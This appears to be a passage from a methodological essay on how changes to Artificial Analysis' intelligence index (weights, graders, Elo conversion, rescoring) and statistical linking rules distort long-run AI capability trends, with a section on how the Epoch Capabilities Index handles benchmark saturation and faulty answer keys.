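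| Component | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench (2.1, then 4.0 from version 4.3) | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15% |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |
| AA-Omniscience (both measures) | 12% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
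| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in 5.0) | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – | – |
| CritPt (v2 hard subset in 5.0) | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15% |
| *Tests with private questions or answers* | 18% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| *Agentic tests* | 50% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The two totals in italics show the changes of purpose. Private tests went from under a fifth of the weight to three fifths in about four months. The version 5.0 figure includes FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks as a private dataset. Artificial Analysis adopted private tests to stop laboratories from gaming the index, for example by training on published questions. If some models had benefited from training on public questions, their scores would fall when the index moved to private ones, even though their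 ability had not changed.

Agentic benchmarks made up half the index's weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 70% in version 5.0. CritPt accounts for 10 points of that 70%. In earlier versions of the index, models answered CritPt's physics problems directly, while in version 5.0 they have programming tools and up to 50 turns. A trend across this change would mix progress in physics with progress in using tools.

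A single update can also address both the index's purpose and saturation. Artificial Analysis described the upgraded tests in version 4.1 as harder, more realistic and better at separating leading models. Its reasons for version 4.3 included reduced saturation, real-world relevance and private tests.

In version 5.0, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience and CritPt. It also deleted AA-Omniscience's published questions and added new ones, leaving 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It cut CritPt's revised set of 70 problems to 40 by removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 12 of the other 40 scores 60% on the full set but 30% on the remaining 40. At a weight of 10%, removing the 30 problems lowers that model's index by 3 points.

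Removing the 30 problems also makes the component more sensitive to differences between models. If one of those seven models solves seven more problems than another, the gap between their scores rises from 10 percentage points on a test of 70 problems to 17.5 on a test of 40, even though neither model has changed.

Humanity's Last Exam, which remained in the index until version 5.0, selected its questions partly by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and other 2024 models. Artificial Analysis warns that the test may be biased against those models and discourages using it to compare them with later ones. If so, the component exaggerates how much models have improved since 2024.

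The scoring rule also affects headroom. On AutomationBench-AA, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under the index's rule, which gives partial credit for each completed objective, but it fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only fully completed workflows would have left later models almost twice as much room to improve on the same tasks.

### Changes of grading

The best-documented grading change came in version 4.1.1, when Artificial Analysis replaced the AI graders for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience with one newer model and adopted a corrected edition of τ³-Banking. According to the company, most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2.

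Artificial Analysis estimated that random error in the index was below 1%, according to VentureBeat, so most of these shifts were no larger than noise. An increase of 2.7 points is harder to dismiss, since only three points separated the top three models in July. Scores also tended to rise. Random errors would cancel out across many models, but a grader that wrongly rejects correct answers lowers all their scores.

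Version 4.2 removed similar errors. Its new edition of AA-LCR corrected the answer keys for 16 of the test's 100 questions. AA-LCR makes up 5% of the index, so these corrections could change a model's index by at most 0.8 points. The company also raised the time limit for grading SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had counted as failures. Both corrections raised the highest score a capable model could reach.

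### How Elo ratings enter the index

For AA-Briefcase's Elo rating, judges compare two models' work on the same task for quality of analysis and presentation. The company combines these results with a checklist of pass-or-fail requirements, and sets the scale by fixing GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000. It then calculates

component score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The clamp turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, which contributes 3.75 index points at a weight of 15%. Each further 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points, until the component reaches its ceiling at 2,500.

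Elo differences represent the log-odds of winning a comparison, so the component can keep rising in a straight line where a percentage score would already be flattening, until it stops abruptly at its ceiling of 2,500. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that rating should beat the 1,000-point anchor about 5,600 times for each loss. Ratings might also stall much earlier, if submissions become so good that the judges can no longer tell which is better.

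Artificial Analysis may change the reference values as models improve, so that the component still separates them. This would bend the index even if the tests and weights stayed the same. For example, moving the range from 500–2,500 to 1,000–3,000 would lower the index score of every model rated between 1,000 and 2,500 by 3.75 points. Narrowing it to 500–2,000 would make each Elo point within that range add a third more to the index.

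Artificial Analysis' home page showed in August 2026 that version 4.1.1 used the same conversion for GDPval-AA. At the test's weight of 20%, every 100 Elo points added one point to the index. In June, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,818 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,638. If version 4.1 already used this conversion, the test accounted for 1.8 points of Fable 5's four-point lead.

Elo ratings are relative, so a new model's results can change the ratings of models that nobody has retested. To keep these changes out of its index, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model. The ratings on its website can still change, so category scores calculated from the current ratings can differ from the official total, as Sebastian Raschka found.

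Freezing ratings keeps old totals steady, but two models added months apart may have ratings based on different sets of opponents and judges. Version 4.3.1 changed the judges. Version 4.3.2 then adopted a statistical method that accounts for the judges' reliability, which shifted the ratings but largely preserved their order.

### Stability through model launches

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis acknowledged that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through several major model launches. It then decided that the leading models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5, and brought some of the planned changes forward. Version 4.0 had kept the same basket of benchmarks for five months, whereas Artificial Analysis released versions 4.2, 4.3, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 all in September.

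An index can misstate how much a new model improves on the last one, either because its benchmarks have saturated or because they were changed and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. For example, GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points under version 4.2 and by 6 points in the version 4.3 results that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a few days later. Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%, accounted for 1.9 of those 6 points.

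Claude Fable 5.1 led alone under version 4.2 but shared the lead with Astra under version 4.3, so a ranking published during a launch week can depend on which version is in use. This is not evidence of favouritism, and Artificial Analysis described the update as part of its existing plan for version 5.

### Which older models received new scores

Version 4.1.1 was the only one for which the company stated plainly that all its published results had moved to the new version. Its home page that month included a chart of the leading models over time on that version. Applying a grading change to old models is easier than adding a new test, because the publisher can regrade stored answers instead of running every old model on the new test.

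Coverage under version 4.0 is less clear. In April 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko gave model rankings out of 461 for the index, 367 for AA-Omniscience and 339 for GDPval-AA. At least 122 models, about a quarter, therefore had an index score but no listed GDPval-AA score. Artificial Analysis may have estimated the missing results, which Sebastian Raschka notes it sometimes does while a full evaluation is pending, or the lists may have been incomplete.

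Version 5.0 left a much larger gap. Globaia, which runs an online dashboard about AI progress, used the index for its chart of leading models until November 2026. It switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index then, saying that version 5 had "re-scored only the newest models" and could no longer show progress since 2023.

Artificial Analysis' version history does not give the number of models rescored for version 5.0, but Raschka's gallery supports the main part of the claim. On 2 November 2026, 87 models in the gallery had a page on Artificial Analysis' website, and only 15 of those had a version 5.0 total.

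The 15 models in this count were not necessarily the newest. The gallery concentrates on models whose internal design is public, so the proportion may differ for other models. The snapshot was taken only weeks after version 5.0 launched, so more scores may have been added later. The next update, 5.0.1, regraded all models on CritPt v2, but regrading cannot produce results for models that had never been run on the test.

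Cost is a likely reason for the gap. Running version 4.0 cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder. Version 5.0 requires about 6,400 runs per model, including repeated attempts. Roughly 1,900 of these runs are agentic, with limits of up to 1,000 steps.

The new tests would be unfair to some older models even if money were no obstacle. GDP.pdf supplies the full text of each document, and Artificial Analysis records a zero if the model cannot accept the input. Many models from 2023 could read only a few thousand words at a time. They would score zero on any document that exceeded their limit, however well they could reason about shorter ones.

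## Joining scores from two versions of an index

Artificial Analysis does not rescore every older model when it changes its index, so anyone who wants a long series has to convert scores from one version to another. The usual method, linking, estimates each model's missing score from the paired scores of overlap models, which have a score under both versions. For this index, the estimates are often wrong by several points, which is enough to create a bend or hide one.

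### Finding the overlap models

The two scores in a pair should differ only in the version of the index. Reasoning effort is the easiest setting to mismatch. Under version 4.1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 at maximum effort and 42 without reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Pairing the maximum-effort score with a no-reasoning score from a later version would include this 19-point difference in the apparent effect of the version change.

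Dates and labels need the same care, because a model's page normally shows only its latest score. The script that updates Raschka's gallery checks the exact model name and the index version before changing anything.

An analyst can calculate a constant shift from one model scored on both versions, or a straight-line conversion from two, but then has no other models to check the result against. With more models, the analyst can see how far each converted score is from the actual one.

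### Four linking rules

Let *x* be a score under the old version, *y* a score under the new one, and *x̄* and *ȳ* their averages over the overlap models. SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each rule gives *L*(*x*), the estimated new score of a model whose old score was *x*.

| Rule | Formula | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | *L*(*x*) = *x* + (*ȳ* − *x̄*) | Gaps between models in points |
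| Ratio | *L*(*x*) = *x* × *ȳ* / *x̄* | Gaps between models in per cent |
| Linear (mean and spread) | *L*(*x*) = *ȳ* + [SD(*y*) / SD(*x*)] × (*x* − *x̄*) | Distance from the average, in standard deviations |
| Equipercentile | *L*(*x*) = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*)) | Rank |

In the last row, *F*(*x*) is the share of overlap models that scored *x* or less under the old version, and *G* is the same function for the new version. The rule converts an old score that matched or beat 80% of these models into the new score that matches or beats 80% of them. It can fit a curved relationship between old and new scores, but it needs many models to be reliable.

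Ordinary regression, a possible fifth choice, converts old scores to new by a rule that is not the reverse of its rule for converting new scores to old. For the nine models in the next example, regression converts an old score of 61.4 to 55.3, and a second regression from new scores to old converts 55.3 to 60.4, one point below the original. Converting 61.4 to the new version and back with the linear rule gives exactly 61.4.

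### When two tests are interchangeable

Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, reserves the term "equating" for the best case, in which scores from two tests are made interchangeable. An examination board needs this when candidates sit different papers in spring and autumn. The tests must measure the same thing with the same reliability. The conversion must work in both directions and be the same for every group of candidates, and no candidate should have a reason to prefer one paper to the other.

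Tests with different content cannot meet these conditions, whatever statistical method is used. The SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have conversion tables, but these describe an average relationship in a particular group of students. A student who is stronger in one exam's subjects may do better on that exam than the table predicts.

Joining versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 comes close to equating, because both use the same set of tests and differ mostly in their graders. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives version 4.1 scores from the day before the change, and its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives version 4.1.1 scores from September. Claude Opus 5 went from 61 to 63, Claude Fable 5 from 60 to 62, GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61 and Muse Spark 1.1 from 51 to 53. Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7, so adding 2 points to the old scores works well for all five models.

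All five leading models rose by more than a point, even after allowing for rounding. Artificial Analysis reported that most models had moved by less than a point, which may be true of its full list but understates the change among leading models. The top score rose three points between mid-July and early August. Regrading accounts for about two of those points and the release of Claude Opus 5 for only one, although going by the release dates, the new model would seem to have contributed more.

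### From version 4.0 to version 4.1

Nine models with scores under both versions give a first test of the rules.

| Model | Developer | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 56.8 | 51 | −5.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
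| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | Meta | 52 | 43 | −9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

Most of the old scores come from the copy of the leaderboard that MEO Advisors published in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' own pages confirm several of them, including the 61.4 it reported for Claude Opus 4.8 at the model's launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The old scores for Kimi K2.6 and Muse Spark 1.0 come from Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) and *Muse Spark* (2026). The new scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.1 and, for GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark 1.0, from its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). MEO Advisors' copy does not show effort settings. If its DeepSeek score came from a lower setting than the maximum used under version 4.1, the true drop was larger than 7.5.

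The average drop is 8.6 points, but only Muse Spark 1.0 lost close to that amount. Across the nine models, the typical error (root mean square) is 2.5 points for the constant shift, 2.9 for the ratio rule, 2.1 for the linear rule and 2.5 for the equipercentile rule. These figures make the rules look more accurate than they are, because the rules were calculated from the same nine models. Random error is estimated at below 1%, so chance and rounding can explain only a small part of the errors.

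No formula does much better, because models can change order between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led GPT-5.4 by 0.4 points under version 4.0 but trailed it by 5 under version 4.1. All four rules keep models in their old order, so the equipercentile rule gives Gemini 51 and GPT-5.4 46, when their actual scores were 46 and 51.

A change in the mix of skills fits this pattern. Version 4.1 raised the weight of the agents category, which includes GDPval-AA, from 25% to 34%. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), Gemini trailed GPT-5.5 by about 470 Elo points on an earlier edition of that test.

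The drops also differ by developer. The three models from Anthropic and OpenAI lost between 5.2 and 5.8 points, and the other six lost between 7.5 and 11.8. The shift calculated from the first group is 5.5 points, and the shift from the second is 10.2, so the conversion fails the requirement that it be the same for every group. The result also depends on which overlap models are used. An analyst with scores only for Claude and GPT models would find a small, consistent drop and have no reason to doubt it.

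### From version 4.1.1 to version 4.3

The next pair of versions is harder to link, even though all the overlap models are strong ones.

| Model and effort setting | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 61 | 53 | −8 |
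| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | 61 | 45 (version 4.3.2) | −16 |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 61 | 44 (version 4.3.2) | −17 |

The old score for GPT-6 Astra is the company's launch figure, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Most of the new scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3, but the last two come from its *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Grok 4.6*, which uses version 4.3.2. The difference probably matters little, because Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort have the same rounded scores under both versions.

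Four entries scored 61 under version 4.1.1 and now score 53, 47, 45 and 44. A linking rule can convert 61 to only one number. The number with the smallest maximum error, 48.5, would still be wrong by 4.5 points for both Astra and Grok 4.6. Collecting more overlap models would not help, because the old totals contain no information that separates these four.

Component scores can partly explain why two models tie under one version of an index but not under another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares Astra with Sol, which had the same score under version 4.1.1 but scored 6 points lower under version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of four tests that were not in version 4.1.1, accounts for 1.9 of those 6 points. The other three add about 1.5 points together. Astra scored about 9 percentage points higher than Sol on AutomationBench-AA, 4 percentage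 points higher on GDP.pdf, and about 90 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, but that test's weight had fallen from 20% to 10%, so the result lowered Astra's relative score by less.

From version 4.3 to version 5 of the index, Astra's score rose from 53 to 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, while Muse Spark 1.3's fell from 48 to 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Muse Spark had led Astra by 1 point under version 4.1.1, but it trailed by 5 under version 4.3 and by 20 under version 5.

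Astra's effort settings show that a link can fit its data closely and still predict another model's score badly. The five settings, from maximum to low, scored 53, 52, 51, 50 and 46 under version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Muse Spark 1.3*. Under version 5, they scored 57, 55, 55, 52 and 43. A linear link fits all five pairs to within 1.4 points. Muse Spark's old score of 48 is well inside the range, yet the link predicts a new score of 47.5 when the actual score is 37. Five settings of one model share the same strengths and weaknesses, so they amount to little more than one overlap model.

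### What the error does to a trend

The size of the error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If *s* is the standard deviation of the overlap models' changes and *n* is the number of models, then for a constant shift

error in the average shift = *s* / √*n*

error for one converted model = *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

From version 4.0 to 4.1, *s* is 2.7 and *n* is 9, which gives 0.9 points for the average and 2.8 points for a single model. The larger figure applies to a frontier series because the series consists of single models. Both formulas treat the overlap models as a random sample of the models to be converted, which is an optimistic assumption given the split between developers.

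Linking versions 4.0 and 4.1 by the average drop in scores, 8.6 points, nearly doubles the gain from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 scored 60.2 under version 4.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 under version 4.1. Subtracting 8.6 from GPT-5.5's score gives 51.6, and so an apparent gain of 7.4 points. But GPT-5.5 actually scored 55 under version 4.1, so the gain was 4 points.

The frontier series has the same problem. The leading score was 50 in January 2026 under version 4.0 and 60 in June under version 4.1. Converting the January score to version 4.1 gives 44.8 with the smallest of the nine drops and 38.2 with the largest. The frontier therefore rose by 15 to 22 points in about five months, or 3.0 to 4.4 points a month. If it then rose by 3.7 points a month under the new version, that could be read as an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which drop is used.

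An error in the link between versions distorts the estimated trend more when the readings are closer together. An error of 2.8 points changes the trend by 2.8 points a year if the readings are a year apart, but by about 8.5 points a year if they are four months apart. Adding more models on either side of the break does not reduce this error, because the link moves all the converted scores together.

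The choice of rule can also create a bend by itself. A constant shift leaves the slope of the old series unchanged. In the nine-model example, the ratio rule multiplies that slope by 0.85, and the linear rule multiplies it by 1.58 because the new scores are more spread out than the old ones. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year both before and after the break. The linear rule would raise the earlier growth to 15.8 points a year, so growth would appear to slow by more than a third after the break. That slowdown could be real if one old point represented more capability than one new point among models of that strength. The paired scores alone cannot establish this, since a change in the mix of skills can also widen the spread.

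### Above the strongest overlap model

The three formula-based rules give the same result for a model with the average old score, and their results diverge as scores move away from that average. They therefore differ most for frontier models. New models soon score higher than any model that existed when the version changed, and the publisher usually has no reason to run them on the discarded tests.

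Claude Fable 5 allows a rare check of these rules because it came out a week before version 4.1 and has scores on both versions. It scored 64.9 at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 3.5 points more than the strongest of the nine overlap models. The constant shift predicts a new score of 56.3, the ratio rule 54.9 and the linear rule 61.6. The actual new score was 60. The equipercentile rule cannot produce a prediction because no overlap model scored as high as Claude Fable 5 on the old version.

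A shift calculated only from the Anthropic and OpenAI models does better, predicting 59.4. But separate links for different developers don't always work, because at the next break two OpenAI models with the same old score, Astra and Sol, fell by 8 and 14 points.

When models approach the maximum score on component tests, the relationship between two versions of an index curves at the top. By September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort had reached 86% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 94% on GPQA Diamond. Those tests made up 22% of the weight of version 4.1.1, but perfect scores on both would have added only 2.6 points to the model's total. A stronger model could gain much more on their harder replacements. At the top of the range, each point gained on the new version therefore corresponds to a smaller gain on the old one, and a straight line fitted to weaker models misses this change.

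The earlier example with five invented benchmarks, in which the publisher replaced the two easiest with harder ones, shows how large the effect can be. Models with capabilities of 4, 6 and 8 score 50.0, 69.6 and 87.2 on the old basket and 12.8, 30.4 and 50.0 on the new one. Adding 37.9 to a new score recovers the old score to within 1.4 points for all three. A later model with a capability of 12 scores 87.2 on the new basket. Adding 37.9 gives it 125.1 on a scale that ends at 100, when it would actually score 99.6 on the old basket.

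The figure of 125.1 is useless as an estimate of the old score, but it may still be a fair extension of the scale. In this example, the linked series keeps rising by roughly 18 to 20 points a year, in line with the steady growth in capability, whereas the old index would have flattened. The extension works because the new benchmarks have the same spacing and steepness as the old ones. With real benchmarks, it would require evidence that a point represents the same gain in capability on both sides of the break, and there are no overlap models above the old frontier to provide that evidence.

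### Chains of links

A series that crosses several versions needs several links, one after another. Economists do this routinely with price indices. When a shop stops selling a product, a statistics office can record the old product and its replacement in the same month and join their price series there. If *s* is the month of overlap and *t* a later month,

linked index at *t* = old index at *s* × new index at *t* / new index at *s*

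The overlap method used in price indices is the ratio rule with a single overlap point. It treats the whole price difference between the old and new products in the month of overlap as a difference in quality, much as linking two versions of a capability index treats the whole difference in scores as a difference in the tests.

Chained price indices can drift even if every link is correct by its own formula. Suppose shoppers buy ten bottles each of two drinks at $1. The next week, the first drink costs 50 cents, and they buy 30 bottles of it and five of the other. In the third week, both cost $1 again. Weighted by the first week's purchases, prices fall by 25% in the second week. Weighted by the second week's purchases, they rise by 75% in the third. The chained index rises by 31% overall (0.75 × 1.75 ≈ 1.31), although both prices are back where they started.

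Benchmark baskets can drift in a similar way, because the overlap models change from one link to the next. For example, a publisher might move from basket A to basket B and find that the overlap models lose 10 points on average. If developers then train their models for tasks like those in basket B, the new overlap models might gain only 4 points when the publisher returns to basket A a year later. The chain would then convert an old score of 50 on basket A into 44 on the same basket.

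Two models have scores under both version 4.0 and version 4.3, so their scores can be used to test a real chain. The constant shifts are −8.6 from version 4.0 to 4.1, +2 from 4.1 to 4.1.1, and −12.2 from 4.1.1 to 4.3 (the average for the six models with a version 4.3 score), a total of −18.8. The chain predicts 46.1 for Claude Fable 5, which actually scored 50, and 35.0 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which actually scored 26.

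If the errors at each step were independent, their squares would add up, and the typical error of the whole chain would be about 3.7 points. MiMo's error of 9.0 is more than twice that. Its score fell by more than the average at both major changes, which is plausible if both changes favoured similar skills. When successive versions shift toward the same skills, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out, and chained scores become less accurate for models that lack those skills as the chain gets longer.

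Direct pairs avoid this accumulation, so a model scored under both the first and last versions is more useful than several that each cover only one step. Such models tend to be few. Raschka's gallery avoids conversion and lets readers rank models by either their version 4.3.2 or their version 5.0 totals.

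## How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets past ceilings and where it can still bend

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from old and new benchmarks together and re-estimates every model when it adds data, so there are no separate versions to link. A model that has reached the ceiling of one benchmark can still rise on a harder one, which is why *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". That label is fair as long as enough benchmarks have headroom. Even then, new data or a new rule can change the slope of the index over time, without a version number to show when the change happened.

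### From a table of scores to a scale

The index uses the logistic curve introduced earlier, which gives a model's expected score from its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *d* and steepness *a*. Epoch AI starts with only the scores and looks for the values of *C*, *d* and *a* that best reproduce them.

An invented example has three models and two benchmarks, both with a steepness of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, so its capability is 2 units above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the harder one's. The harder benchmark is therefore 4 units more difficult. Model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so it is 4 units more capable than model A, although the two never took the same benchmark.

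Real scores never agree this neatly, so the result is a compromise between them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which makes 255 numbers. The researchers had to fix two by convention and estimated the other 253 from the scores, or about one number for every five scores.

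The scale needs two fixed values because shifting or stretching it leaves every expected score unchanged. The paper sets WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1, while the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In an early edition, the second anchor was GPT-5 at medium effort. Epoch AI now combines each model's settings, so the anchor is GPT-5's best result on each benchmark.

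The scale depends on models like B, which connect benchmarks of different difficulty. In the scores that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks, no model had results on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five models had results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, which is between GSM8K and FrontierMath in difficulty. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Scores this close to the ends of the curve give only a rough estimate of how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, so the index needs other benchmarks to connect them.

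### How a full benchmark loses its influence

Epoch AI assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score *p* with a standard deviation of 2*s*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the benchmark's noise level at the midpoint of its curve. Dividing this by the slope of the curve, *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), gives the approximate error in a capability estimate that rests on a single score:

error in capability ≈ 2*s* / (*a* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))

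The next table shows the results of this formula for ARC-AGI (steepness 0.21) and WeirdML (steepness 0.08), assuming a noise level of 10 percentage points for both.

| Expected score | Error with ARC-AGI's steepness | Error with WeirdML's steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 3.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 99% | 9.6 points | 25.1 points |

When several scores are combined into one estimate, each score's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its error. A score of 99% therefore has about 1/25 the influence of a 50% score on the same benchmark. In a weighted average, by contrast, a saturated benchmark keeps its full weight even though it no longer adds anything.

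An old benchmark stays useful for the models it can separate. Llama 2-13B scored 34% on GSM8K and Llama 2-70B scored 70%, and those results keep the two 2023 models apart on the scale even as later models improve. A GSM8K score would add almost no information about GPT-5, but GPT-5's 27% on FrontierMath is informative. The series can continue without running new models on old tests.

### Priors, intervals and entry rules

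Ho and colleagues fitted a single set of values by minimizing the squared errors, with a penalty on large values to keep the calculation stable. This kind of penalty normally pulls the values for models with little data towards zero.

The current method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a range of values that seem possible for each unknown before looking at the data, and uses the benchmark scores to work out which values are plausible. Epoch AI reports the average of the plausible values as a model's score, with a 90% interval. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers' names or computing power, so it doesn't push the trend towards a straight line over time.

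The prior for capability is flat, with every value from −50 to 50 on the internal scale equally likely, so it does not pull a frontier model's estimate towards the average of earlier models. For steepness, by contrast, Epoch AI assumes that benchmarks are broadly similar and learns from the data how much they vary, so a new benchmark with few results gets a steepness close to the typical one.

That assumption can distort distances between the newest models. Suppose a new benchmark has a true steepness of 0.21, but the calculation uses 0.10. Two models that score 50% and 88% on it would then appear 20 points apart when the true gap is 9.5. More results on the benchmark would correct the error and shrink the gap, although neither model had changed.

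A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, but once it qualifies, all its scores count. This rule is stricter than the older minimum of four benchmarks. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no index value. The strongest model could therefore be missing from the frontier series, though a missing value is less misleading than a poor estimate.

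### When answer keys are wrong

Epoch AI's curve rises towards 100%, but a benchmark with faulty answer keys does not. Suppose 3% of the keys on a benchmark are wrong, so that even a perfect model scores 97%. On the curve, a score of 97% corresponds to a capability of

*C* = *d* + ln(0.97 / 0.03) / *a* = *d* + 3.48 / *a*

With ARC-AGI's steepness, 3.48 / *a* is 16.6 points, and with WeirdML's it is 43.5. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, so the limits would be 162 and 189. Models with true capabilities of 170 and 185 would both score about 97% on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, and that score alone would put them both at 162.

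Larger error rates are far more damaging. The first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had a ceiling of about 60%, which corresponds to only 0.41 / *a* above its difficulty. That is 2 points at ARC-AGI's steepness and 5 points at WeirdML's.

Other benchmarks can outweigh a capped one, but its effect on a model's estimate does not shrink as models improve. Under Epoch AI's noise assumptions, once an estimate is well above the capped benchmark's limit, each further point makes a score of 97% about 19% less likely if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI. Suppose a very strong model scores 97% on such a benchmark and about 50% on one like WeirdML, with a noise level of 10 percentage points. The capped benchmark would lower the model's estimate by about 5 points. With four benchmarks like WeirdML instead of one, it would lower the estimate by only 1.3 points.

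The index can therefore flatten gradually as more of its benchmarks reach ceilings and fewer remain to offset them. It would then rise again when Epoch AI added a harder test. The best fit might also give the faulty benchmark a lower steepness or a higher noise level, which would reduce that benchmark's influence but distort the positions of weaker models.

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key has a limit in this calculation, because Epoch AI lowers scores of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. On the curve, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 6.91 / *a* above the benchmark's difficulty. With ARC-AGI's difficulty and steepness, that capability is 178, only 4 points above the 174 that Globaia gives for the leading model in November 2026.

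Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in benchmarks impose ceilings, and suggest choosing benchmarks carefully or giving more weight to reliable ones. Adding each benchmark's ceiling to the curve would address the problem more directly. Epoch AI normalises scores before it applies the entry rule, and dividing by a known ceiling would solve the problem for errors already found. It would not correct for undiscovered errors, which tend to matter most on new, difficult benchmarks that few people have checked.

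### Few hard benchmarks at the top

Models can come close to the maximum score on even the hardest benchmarks within months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on the corrected version of the fourth. Claude Opus 4.5, the early 2026 model it was compared with, had scored below 10% on the fourth tier. If both of Claude Fable 5's scores had been three percentage points higher, neither would have counted towards the four that a model needs.

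The index's 90% intervals widen as suitable tests run out. In the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (which scored 149.6), 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 (156.5), and 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 (162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8). At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 6.4 points is about five and a half months of progress.

Part of this widening comes from the anchors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values, and uncertainty grows with distance from them in either direction. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, 4 points below the lower anchor, has an interval more than 9 points wide. Some small models from 2023 have intervals wider than 20 points.

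Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of one another at the top of the September table. Their intervals overlap almost completely, but the differences between the models may be less uncertain than the intervals suggest, because their estimates can share errors. If Epoch AI has overestimated the difficulty of a test that all four took, all four values are too high. The frontier series takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, so it tends to favour a model whose estimate is too high by chance.

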